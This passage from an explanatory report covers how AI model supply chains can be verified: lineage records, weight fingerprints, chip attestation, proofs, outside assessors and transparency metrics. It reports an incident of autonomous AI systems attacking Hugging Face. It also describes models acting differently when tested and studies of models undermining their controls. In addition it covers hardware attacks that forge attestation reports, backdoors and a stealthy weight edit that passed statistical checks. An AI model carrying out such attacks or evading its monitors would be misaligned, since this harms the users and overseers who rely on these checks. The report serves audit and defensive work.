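A record that allows only one parent fails in both cases. Suppose the vendor merges its drafting model with a medical model and lists only the drafting model as the parent. If someone later finds a backdoor in the medical model, a search for its descendants will miss the hospital's assistant. Friedman and Leiserson therefore define lineage as "a model or set of models", and warn that merging and extensive retraining make it hard to document. A useful record would also include how each parent was used, because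 someone investigating a backdoor needs to know whether a model received another's weights or was only trained on its answers.

A signature on the lineage field shows who declared the parents, but it cannot reveal a parent that the developer left out.

### Recovering parentage from the weights

Open weights contain evidence of a model's history. Training from scratch starts from random weights, so two independently trained models end up with very different weights. Fine-tuning usually makes small changes to existing weights, so the new model stays close to its parent. A weight fingerprint is a compact set of measurements that is similar for models with similar weights. An investigator can compare the fingerprints of a collection of models to find pairs that are more alike than independent training would explain.

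Ordinary hashes cannot measure how similar two models are. A good fingerprint must do this, and must also work when someone has deliberately disguised a model. For example, someone can reorder a model's internal units without changing its answers, and a number-by-number comparison with the original would then show little resemblance. Fingerprints can avoid this problem by using measurements that do not depend on the order of the units.

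Similarity between weight fingerprints does not by itself show which of two models came first. Fingerprints also cannot detect that a student model was trained from scratch on a teacher's answers, because the two models share no weights. The hospital could not fingerprint the second lab's hosted model because it does not have that model's weights.

False accusations are a serious problem when investigators search large collections. Suppose a test detects 99% of undeclared descendants and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models. If an investigator applies it to 100,000 models, of which 100 are undeclared descendants, it will flag 99 of them along with 999 unrelated models, so only about one flag in eleven will be correct. A developer wrongly accused of copying could lose customers or face a lawsuit over the licence. A match is therefore a good reason to ask for the training records, but it isn't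 enough on its own to justify a public accusation.

### If the cryptography weakens

All signed records depend on mathematical problems that attackers cannot solve in practice. An RSA signature, one common type, is safe only while nobody can work out the two secret prime numbers whose product is part of the public key. Anyone who found them could sign new records as the key's owner, including false records of old events.

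Attacks on digital signatures get stronger as computers and mathematical methods improve. Engineers once widely used 1,024-bit RSA keys but now consider them too short. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break much longer RSA keys, as well as the elliptic-curve keys that Sigstore's model-signing software supports. NIST, the US standards agency, has therefore published standards for post-quantum signatures, which should withstand such a machine.

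A provenance record may have to stay credible for many years, for example if a patient sues over an old discharge letter, so its owners need a way to renew it.

Organizations moving to a stronger signature algorithm would first have to find their signed records and note which algorithm protects each one. They would then verify each old signature while it is still trustworthy and sign a new statement with the stronger algorithm. The new statement should cover the file hashes, the original signature, its certificate and its log entry, so that a future investigator can reconstruct what the first signer vouched for. If the hash function were also in doubt, they would need the original files to calculate new hashes. The log would need stronger signatures too, and everyone who checks the records would need updated software and keys.

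The order matters because once attackers can forge the old signatures, a genuine record from 2026 and a fake one made later may look identical. Independent copies of the log could still show which records existed before forgery became possible, provided the log's hash function remained secure.

Some of the original signers may also have disappeared by then. If the unrelated publisher that compressed the hospital's model had closed its account, the vendor or an archive could sign in its place. The new signature would show only that the new signer had seen a valid record on a certain date, and the hospital would have to decide whether to trust that signer.

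## Attestations by hardware, by proof and by outside assessors

The hospital group knows least about the second lab's hosted model, which checks each draft letter. The bill of materials gives the model's product name but no hash, lineage or list of training data. The lab could sign a statement about the model, but the hospital group would be relying on the lab's word. The group could get better evidence from a chip that reports which software it has loaded, a mathematical proof, or outside assessors whom the lab allows to look inside.

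### How a chip reports what it has loaded

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer. The processor encrypts its memory and stops other programs, including the operating system, from reading or changing what is inside. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check what is running there. If the second lab used such an environment, the check would have six steps:

1. The chip maker puts a secret key in each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
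2. When the lab starts its software, the chip calculates a hash of the code that loads into the protected area. Engineers call this hash the measurement.
3. The hospital's system sends the server a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, the version of the chip's built-in software, the random number, and a public key that the protected program has just created.
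5. The hospital's system checks the signature against the maker's certificate. It also checks that the random number is its own, because otherwise the lab could send an old report.
6. The hospital's system compares the measurement with an expected value. If they match, it encrypts the letter with the public key from the report, so that only the protected program can read it.

If the lab publishes its serving software and the build is reproducible, anyone can compute the expected hash. If the code is secret, the hospital needs someone who has read it to vouch for the hash.

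The model's weights usually load after the program starts, so the program has to hash them separately and add the result to its report. The lab can publish that hash without publishing the weights. The hospital could then tell whether the lab had replaced the weights since the previous week, even if the product name stayed the same, but it would still not know how the lab trained the model.

Large models run mostly on GPUs and other AI accelerators, and a processor's protection does not automatically extend to a separate chip. NVIDIA introduced a protected mode for GPUs with its H100, which has its own key and signs its own reports. The hospital therefore needs evidence about both chips, and data must be encrypted when it travels between them. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) found that the protected mode slowed most typical language model requests by less than 10%.

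The trust anchor here is the chip maker, or two makers if the processor and GPU come from different companies. The hospital relies on their designs, their built-in software and the secrecy of their keys.

### TRACE and evidence about running agents

A measurement taken at startup does not cover what the software does afterwards. This matters most for AI agents, which act by calling other programs. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open format for recording an agent's activity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* compares such a record to a tamper-proof receipt.

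In *TRACE v0.1*, the developers describe a record as one signed file that links the policy the agent ran under, the hardware environment, the classification of the data, and the tools the agent used. A record from the hospital's assistant might show that the checking software handled a letter marked confidential, under a policy that forbids keeping copies, and looked up two drugs in a database. The signature protects these entries from later changes, but someone still has to mark the letter correctly and write a sensible policy.

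OPAQUE, a company that sells this kind of protected computing, developed TRACE with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and gave the format to the Linux Foundation (2026) in August. TRACE reuses existing standards, including SLSA. The institute is contributing post-quantum protection so that old records stay credible. The foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, though downloads are a poor measure of how many organisations rely on the format. According to the June preview, the format might change before version 1.0.

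An executive at OPAQUE argues that runtime evidence works as a standard only if the vendor that produces it does not control it. The format meets that condition because the foundation owns it, but this does not change who makes the chips that sign the records, and the chipmakers AMD and Intel are among the supporters.

Related standards are also at an early stage. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, a draft open for comment until the end of August 2026, is meant to address the industry's lack of a standard way to keep checking a machine after it has started.

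### Attacks by whoever holds the machine

In 2025 academic researchers published three attacks on trusted execution environments: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, they placed a small device between a server's processor and its memory. The Battering RAM device cost about $50, and the equipment for the other two cost less than $1,000.

The attacks exploit a shortcut in how these processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so someone who watches the memory traffic can look for repeated patterns. WireTap and TEE.fail used such patterns to recover the keys that sign attestation reports. With one of these keys, an attacker can sign a report about a protected environment that does not exist. TEE.fail showed that stolen processor keys could also undermine attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs.

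Intel and AMD replied that attacks of this kind need physical access to the machine and that their products are not designed to resist them. That is a reasonable answer for a hospital worried about internet hackers or other customers of the same cloud, but a poor one for a hospital that suspects the lab of swapping in a cheaper model, because a lab that owns its servers has the physical access required.

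If the lab rents its servers, it would need the cloud company's help to carry out the attack. The hospital could also accept only reports from chips that a known cloud company has registered as its own, which would make a key stolen from a chip elsewhere useless. In both cases the cloud company becomes a trust anchor alongside the chip maker.

### Proofs that a model produced an output

A mathematical proof could show that a particular model produced a particular answer, no matter who owned the machine it ran on. The hospital would not have to repeat the whole computation, because checking a result can take far less work than producing it.

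Most of the computation in running a language model is multiplying large matrices, or tables of numbers. Suppose the lab claims that multiplying matrix *A* by matrix *B* gives matrix *C*. If each has 4,096 rows and columns, repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications of individual numbers. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a faster check in the 1970s. The verifier multiplies *B* by a column of random numbers, *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares the answer with *C* times *r*. This takes about 50 million multiplications.

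If all the arithmetic wraps round at a prime number *p*, as a clock wraps round at 12, a wrong *C* has at most a 1/*p* chance of passing, which is negligible when *p* has 19 digits. When *C* is wrong, at least one entry of *AB* − *C* is not zero. Whatever the other numbers in *r* are, only one of the *p* possible values for the number that multiplies this entry could hide the error.

Freivalds's check requires the verifier to see the matrices. Newer proof systems use related random checks but can keep the weights secret. The lab first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each request, it then gives a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it computed the answer from that request using weights that match the commitment, without revealing the weights.

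These proofs are still very slow to produce. *zkPyTorch* (2025) reported about 150 seconds of proving for each token (a word or part of a word) from a model with eight billion weights. At that rate, a 100-token comment on one discharge letter would take more than four hours to prove, and the second lab's model is probably much larger. Many proof systems also need whole-number arithmetic, so the model in the proof may differ slightly from the one the lab would normally run.

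*TOPLOC* (2025) describes a method that gives strong evidence and takes less computation than a proof. While the model generates text, the provider saves a compact summary of the model's internal values, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A verifier with the same weights processes the finished text, which is faster than generating it, and compares the resulting values with the summary, allowing for small rounding differences between chips. In the published tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or number format and raised no false alarms. It would avoid the mistaken accusations that a word-for-word comparison of outputs can produce. The hospital does not have the second lab's weights, but an auditor inside the lab could use the method.

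The trust anchor for a zero-knowledge proof is the mathematics behind it and the software that checks it. The hospital also has to know that the commitment belongs to the model named in its contract. Even a perfect proof would not show whether the model had found the dosing error in the letter.

### Machine-checked proofs about software

Engineers can also prove that a program has a property for every possible input, not only the ones they tested. They write the property and the proof in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker confirms each step. This works much better for ordinary software than for model weights, because every instruction in a program has a defined meaning.

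Such proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. The proof for seL4, a small operating system core, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic carried out the project with Theorem.

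The proved properties are narrower than the phrase "proved secure" suggests. For one library for RISC-V chips, the proof shows that test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It covers only programs that do one task at a time, and it does not show that the library gives correct answers. Claude had to fix bugs in some of the libraries before it could prove anything about them, so the proofs do not apply to older versions of those libraries.

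The trust anchors are the proof checker and whoever decided what to prove. The hospital does not have to trust Claude's reasoning, because the checker would reject an invalid step. But a person has to read the statement Claude proved and confirm that it matters. For instance, a proof that a library has no memory errors would not have stopped either LiteLLM attack, because a program can steal passwords without memory errors.

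The accuracy of a discharge letter is also hard to define in terms that a proof checker could use, so the hospital needs people to assess claims of this kind.

### How far assessors can see

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) ranks audits by what the auditors can examine:

- With black-box access, they send requests to the model and read its answers.
- Grey-box access adds some of its internal values, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word.
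- White-box access lets them study all the weights and train the model further.
- "Outside-the-box" access covers the things around the model, such as training data, documents and the developer's own test results.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) grades audits by the assurance they provide rather than by the access the auditor had. Its four levels run from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Grading by access is more practical for the hospital, which can ask the second lab what kinds of access an assessor had and get a short answer. Grading by assurance is better at showing what an audit lacks, because an auditor with full access to the weights could still be looking at documents that the company chose.

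*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the safety research organisation Apollo Research, argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. A company may use the model internally for months before then, and much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face. The behaviour arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it.

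### METR at Anthropic and four assessors at OpenAI

Until recently, companies kept tight control over what assessors could publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts with assessors. These contracts required assessors to get written approval before publishing and classed any output from an unreleased model as confidential.

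In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and the raw text of their reasoning.

Anthropic went further in October, when it announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company argued that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious users or competitors, so it would let outsiders study the information and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*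 (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower than he promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

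Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will study how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Its staff will have access to a handful of models and selected internal tests for six weeks, starting in early December. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the staff and can ask for non-public information to be removed from the report. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

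Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She argues that employees matter because they tell assessors what the assessors have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can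 ask to speak to people not on the list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks well of the assessors and their projects but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

The restriction on internal models seems to be the most serious of these limits. Apollo argues for embedding assessors because the worst problems may appear before release, and Transluce would have to leave findings about those problems out of its public report.

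### What METR concluded about Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. It found that the report's evidence did not establish this claim, but agreed with it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered too small and poorly framed, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the claim if it had seen only the report.

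In October, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples omitted from the public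 version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Knowing only that METR agreed with Anthropic would badly mislead a reader. Models are quickly becoming more capable, so an assurance that depends on their limits could stop holding with the next release. The review was also fairly light, because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the new employee-like access. Anthropic had the right to veto or cut the review and did neither.

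In November METR published a deeper investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

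In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Assessors with deeper access to confidential information can reach better-informed conclusions, but they can publish less of the evidence behind them, so outsiders are less able to check those conclusions. After the November cuts, the public had to rely largely on METR's judgement, which made METR the trust anchor.

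### Whether assessors are independent enough

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

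One argument for these arrangements is that they give assessors a right to publish. METR could report that Anthropic had removed important evidence, and Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. These rights make it harder for a company to hide a bad result. But the company can still end the arrangement afterwards, and an assessor that expects this may soften its wording without being asked.

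Assessors' financial dependence on companies is easier to address. In 2025, OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors regardless of their results, and some declined. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot. According to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR also accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Assessors who take no payment need other funding, and they still depend on the company for access.

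Open-weight models are an exception. METR assessed the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen without their developers' involvement, because anyone can download the weights. But the weights do not show how a developer monitors its systems or what happened during training.

Only a legal duty fully answers Gyges's point about authority, because a company cannot withdraw access that the law requires it to give. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose models and demand that those experts be given access. The American arrangements rest on promises, which are much easier to abandon than a statutory duty. Anthropic, for example, has signed a White House accord in which companies pledge to work with external auditors or evaluators.

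METR's findings still have some value despite Gyges's objection, because an assessor that was simply protecting Anthropic would hardly have called the company's report inadequate. But the hospital should give more weight to a dependent assessor's criticism than to its praise, since dependence gives the assessor a reason to be lenient.

### Assurance for ordinary buyers

METR and Transluce study a few leading developers and do not test software for hospitals, so the hospital group would have to hire a commercial firm to assess its assistant. According to the British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), buyers in this market struggle to judge the quality of an assessment, few people have the necessary mix of skills, and assessors often cannot get the information they need from developers. The government plans to bring together a group to work on a code of ethics,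 a description of the skills assessors need, and guidance on access to information. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

Shared criteria would let the hospital compare assessments. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) set up the Appia Foundation to write testing criteria and evaluation guidelines that assessors could apply across the AI supply chain.

Better criteria will not help if the second lab refuses to let an assessor in. The hospital group has the most influence before it signs the contract, so it should ask then for a right of access and for the assessor's right to publish its findings, or at least share them with customers. It should also ask to be told about anything the lab removes from the report.

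## How verifiability has been measured

Researchers can't measure verifiability directly, so they have used several proxies. Some count how often publishers disclose where a model came from, and others score how complete a model's records are. One team tested whether outsiders could reproduce published files exactly. Researchers can also calculate how likely a check is to catch tampering. These measures can give different results for the same model. For example, a compressed model like the hospital's could have detailed, well-organized records and still be impossible for an outsider to reproduce.

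### Disclosure

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, collected the metadata of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025. The metadata listed a training dataset for only 7.1% of the models and a base model (the model they were adapted from) for 29.6%.

These shares are low partly because many uploads are experiments that hardly anyone uses. Fewer than 8% of the models had received a "like" from another user. Three other studies examined a similar question for models that matter more to buyers. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) covers only language models. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, left out models with 100 downloads or fewer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* weights each model by its downloads.

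| Source | Denominator | Share with training data named |
|---|---|---|
| Jewitt and colleagues | All models on Hugging Face, August 2025 | 7.1% |
| *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* | 33,964 language models with dataset metadata, 2024 | 24% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, 2026 | 39.35% |
| *Economies of Open Intelligence* | Downloads, 2025 | 39% |

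The figures are not strictly comparable. The last one counts only training data that people can obtain, and it relies on human readers, while the others rely on metadata. Metadata misses some disclosures. In the 2024 study, researchers read the model cards of 379 models whose metadata named no training dataset, and 12% of the cards named one in their text. If the other models without that metadata were similar, the true share of models that name a training dataset would be about a third, not 24%. Only 2% of the cards they read linked to the data.

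The download-weighted share is probably the best guide for a buyer, and it has fallen by half, from 79.3% in 2022. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open models it examined came with the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

A disclosure can also lack the documents that should accompany it. Jewitt and colleagues examined 4,077 models labelled with one of three permissive licences, which let anyone reuse a work as long as they pass on the licence text and the copyright notice. Only 132 of the models (3.2%) contained both, compared with 74.2% of the applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that they checked in the same way. Their search missed about 6% of relevant files, which is far too few to explain the difference. An indicator that counted licence labels would have given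 all 4,077 models the highest score.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies rather than individual files. It uses 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's most important foundation model, a large model that people adapt for many purposes. Of these questions, 34 cover what went into the model (such as data and computing power), 30 cover the model and its tests, and 36 cover its use after release.

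The researchers scored 13 companies. Seven wrote their own reports. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by 9.7 points on average.

The mean score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The mean had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. Because 55 of the questions were new and only nine were unchanged, the drop since then doesn't reliably measure how much more secretive companies became. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30%, and companies that write their own reports tend to score higher, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page. Some of the decline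 does reflect less disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

Answers to a few of the questions are more informative about verifiability than the total score is. Twelve of the 13 companies published results of capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat them. Four published results of risk tests when they released the model, and only IBM's were repeatable. No company disclosed how much of its test material was also in its training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model solved the problems or had already seen the answers. The average score on the five questions about the properties of the training data was 15%.

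Six companies also did not disclose how they number and retire versions of their models. The hospital group would need this information to notice that the second lab had changed the model that checks its letters.

The index gives points for disclosure, so a company can score well with answers that no one has confirmed. It can also earn a point by stating that it lacks some information and naming the party that has it. That rule is sensible, for the same reason that listing "known unknowns" in a bill of materials is useful, but it means that a score of 95 does not represent 95 disclosed facts. The scores apply to the companies' main models as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have since replaced.

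### Completeness of records

Erfan and colleagues measured how complete an AIBOM would be if built from what publishers already put on Hugging Face. They ran an OWASP Foundation generator on 97,940 models and used its built-in score. The generator divides the fields into five categories and scores each one by multiplying the share of fields present by the category's maximum points.

| Category | Maximum points | Mean share of fields present | Mean points |
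|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Basic information about the model | 20 | 81.75% | 16.4 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.9 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.8 |

The points add up to about 57. The generator then deducts 5% for missing five or more important fields, and 10% or 20% for missing several critical ones. After these penalties, the mean score was 54.31 out of 100.

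The score of a little over half is too generous as a measure of how much of the expected information publishers supply, because it includes 20 points for four required fields that the generator fills in for any model. These fields are the name of the AIBOM format, the format's version, a serial number for the list and the list's own version number. A publisher who had written nothing would still get all 20 points.

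Other points are almost as easy to earn. Nearly every AIBOM had a description of the model, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions (0.22%) were more than placeholder text. A model that had the lowest score found in every category and lost 5% in penalties would total 46.6, which is exactly the lowest total in the sample. The highest total was 68.7, and the mean is only about a third of the way from the lowest to the highest.

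The zeros are misleading too. No AIBOM had an entry for intended use, ethical considerations or training information. Hugging Face's model card template has a section on uses, so it seems much more likely that the generator missed this information than that all 97,940 publishers left it out. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction method may affect which fields appear.

Fields that only some publishers fill in are more informative. A licence appeared in 73.14% of the AIBOMs, technical limitations in 16.74% and an assessment of safety risks in 9.76%. But these figures measure only whether a field was filled in, so a one-line statement that a model "may make mistakes" could count as much as a careful analysis.

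### Success of independent checks

A more demanding indicator is whether an outsider can repeat a step in the chain and get the same result. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) defines the Independent Verifiability Rate as the share of files that a third party can reproduce bit for bit from what the publisher discloses, and applies it to quantized models.

They started with the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no model weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. For one file from each, they looked for four things:

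- the full-precision weights that the publisher compressed
- the version of the quantization software
- the calibration statistics, if the publisher used any, which tell the software which weights to round most carefully
- some record of the build environment, meaning the compiler that turned the software's source code into a working program, the type of chip and the compiler's arithmetic settings

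None of the 198 files had all four, mainly because the GGUF format has no field for the build environment. No file could have passed on its metadata alone, so Liu and Tsai also searched the model cards. Nineteen cards named the release of llama.cpp, the usual quantization program, but none stated the compiler, the type of chip or the arithmetic setting that turned out to matter. The source material was easier to find. An outsider could obtain the weights and any calibration statistics for 148 of the files, or for 111 if the weights had to come from the publisher's own repository.

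The build environment matters because it affects rounding. A machine that keeps three digits calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 as 0.01, because it rounds the product from 5.6088 to 5.61 before subtracting. Some chips can do both operations in one step and round only at the end, which gives 0.0088. Whether a program does this depends on the chip and the compiler. Quantization software does many such calculations to choose a scale for each small block of weights, and a tiny difference can make it choose a different scale and store different numbers.

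### Remaking eight files

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories, all by one publisher that discloses more than most. They used the named release of llama.cpp, the publisher's full-precision weights and its calibration statistics. They matched only one of the eight files when they followed the model cards alone.

The cards omitted whether the compiler allowed the arithmetic shortcut and what precision was used for each part of the model. They named a standard recipe for the precisions, but the publisher had departed from it. Liu and Tsai could read the precisions from the published file and find the compiler setting by trying both options. With both settings supplied, seven of the eight files matched exactly on an ordinary PC processor, and five matched on an Apple one. The file that never matched, despite attempts with six configurations, came from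 an older release of llama.cpp, which adapts to the machine that compiles it.

The trial shows that most of these files are repeatable in principle but lack a small amount of necessary information. The rate of zero therefore depends on the census's rule that the environment must be recorded in writing. An outsider willing to guess the environment could have remade at least three of the 198 files. Nobody knows how many more would match, because Liu and Tsai tested only a handful and chose a publisher that was a favourable case.

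A file can fail the census even if its publisher was honest, and a harmful file can pass. Remaking a file confirms only that the publisher compressed the weights as stated. An attacker can prepare full-precision weights that are harmless until someone compresses them, and an outsider who repeated the compression would reproduce the attack. The publisher also chooses the calibration statistics. When Liu and Tsai recalculated one set from the same sample text, the values were very close but none was identical, and using them changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. The publisher therefore has to supply the statistics as well as a record of the software, settings and sample text.

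Ordinary software scores better than compressed models. In Debian, a widely used version of Linux, more than 96% of packages come out identical when automated tests build them twice in different environments. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Debian figure comes from actual rebuilds and the census counted records. Compressed models might score much better if someone tried to rebuild them all.

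They could also improve quickly. In Liu and Tsai's tests, turning off the arithmetic shortcut made each of the four types of quantized file come out identical on both kinds of processor, and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 0.06%. As of September 2026, llama.cpp left the shortcut on by default. If its developers turned it off by default and recorded the build settings in each file, the rate for new models could rise well above zero even if no publisher became more open.

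### Probability of detecting tampering

Even when every file is repeatable, an auditor may not have time to remake them all. A spot check is cheaper, and its value depends on how likely it is to find a problem. If an attacker has altered *m* of *N* files and an auditor checks *k* of them at random, the probability of finding at least one altered file is

P = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that every checked file is clean.

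Suppose an attacker has altered 10 files in an archive of 1,000, and the auditor checks 100 at random. The first file is clean with probability 990/1,000. If it is, the second is clean with probability 989/999, and so on. Multiplying all 100 fractions gives a probability of about 0.35 that every checked file is clean, so the auditor has about a 65% chance of finding at least one altered file. For a 95% chance, the auditor must check about 260 files.

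Rare tampering is much harder to find. If the attacker has altered only one file, the probability of detection is *k*/*N*, and the auditor has to check 950 files to reach 95%. An attacker who wants to compromise one hospital needs to alter only the file that hospital uses.

The same problem arises inside a single model. Liu and Tsai calculate that a model with seven billion weights has about 27 million blocks that an auditor could check separately. If an attacker has altered 100 of them, about 810,000 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. That is only 3% of the blocks, but the auditor would usually have to download the entire 14-gigabyte original to confirm that the source weights are genuine, so it makes more sense to remake the whole file.

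The formula assumes that the attacker cannot predict which files the auditor will choose, and that a check never misses an altered file. If each check detected an altered file only half the time, the chance of detecting tampering with 100 checks would fall from 65% to about 40%.

Imperfect checks are a realistic worry for quantized models, because even honest copies differ when they are made in different environments. An auditor who doesn't know the environment has to tolerate some differences, and an attacker can hide changes among them. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, Liu and Tsai estimate that about two million small, randomly placed changes could pass as ordinary variation. Fewer changes can have a larger effect if they are chosen carefully. By slightly adjusting the numbers that represent one word, Liu and Tsai made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none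 of their statistical tests detected the change. This worked on two of the three prompts they tried. Recording the build environment also makes spot checks more powerful, because it allows an exact comparison, which would have caught every one of these changes.

### What a good measure reports

If a website that distributes models announced that 90% of them were "verified", the hospital group could not do much with the figure. It would be more useful for the website to report that an outside laboratory tried to remake the 500 compressed files that account for most of the site's downloads, and that 450 matched. The website would also state that each attempt took about an hour on an ordinary computer, and that the laboratory relied on the original developers' signatures for the source weights.

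The success rate is still 90%, but the hospital now knows that it measures whether the files match their sources, not whether the models give correct doses. The hospital also knows the denominator, which affects what the rate describes. A share of all models mostly describes uploads that nobody uses. A share of downloads describes what people run, but it can hide poor records among specialised medical models. The best denominator for the hospital is the components in its own assistant.

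The trust anchor matters because readers may have to trust very different things to accept the same percentage. In the Transparency Index, they mostly have to trust the companies' own statements. In the AIBOM study, they also have to trust a generator that may miss fields. Anyone who remakes a quantized file from the source weights still has to trust those weights, but no longer has to trust the publisher's account of the compression.

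Whether other researchers repeat a measurement depends on how much work it takes. The Transparency Index took its researchers a year. Liu and Tsai read only the first 8 to 16 megabytes of each file instead of downloading many gigabytes, and they published their list of repositories and scoring program, so others can check their result of zero.

A measure should also distinguish actual checks from possible ones. Counting signed models would make NVIDIA's catalogue look thoroughly verified, but many of the systems that download those models never check the signatures.

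## What it means for an AI system to be governable

Even a perfect check changes nothing until someone acts on the result. Suppose the second lab updates its checking model overnight, and the new version stops noticing misplaced decimal points in drug doses. Someone has to find out, decide what to do and make it happen before a patient takes the wrong dose. Governability is the degree to which a party with authority can do this. It depends on four conditions:

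- Knowledge: the authority can learn what matters about the system.
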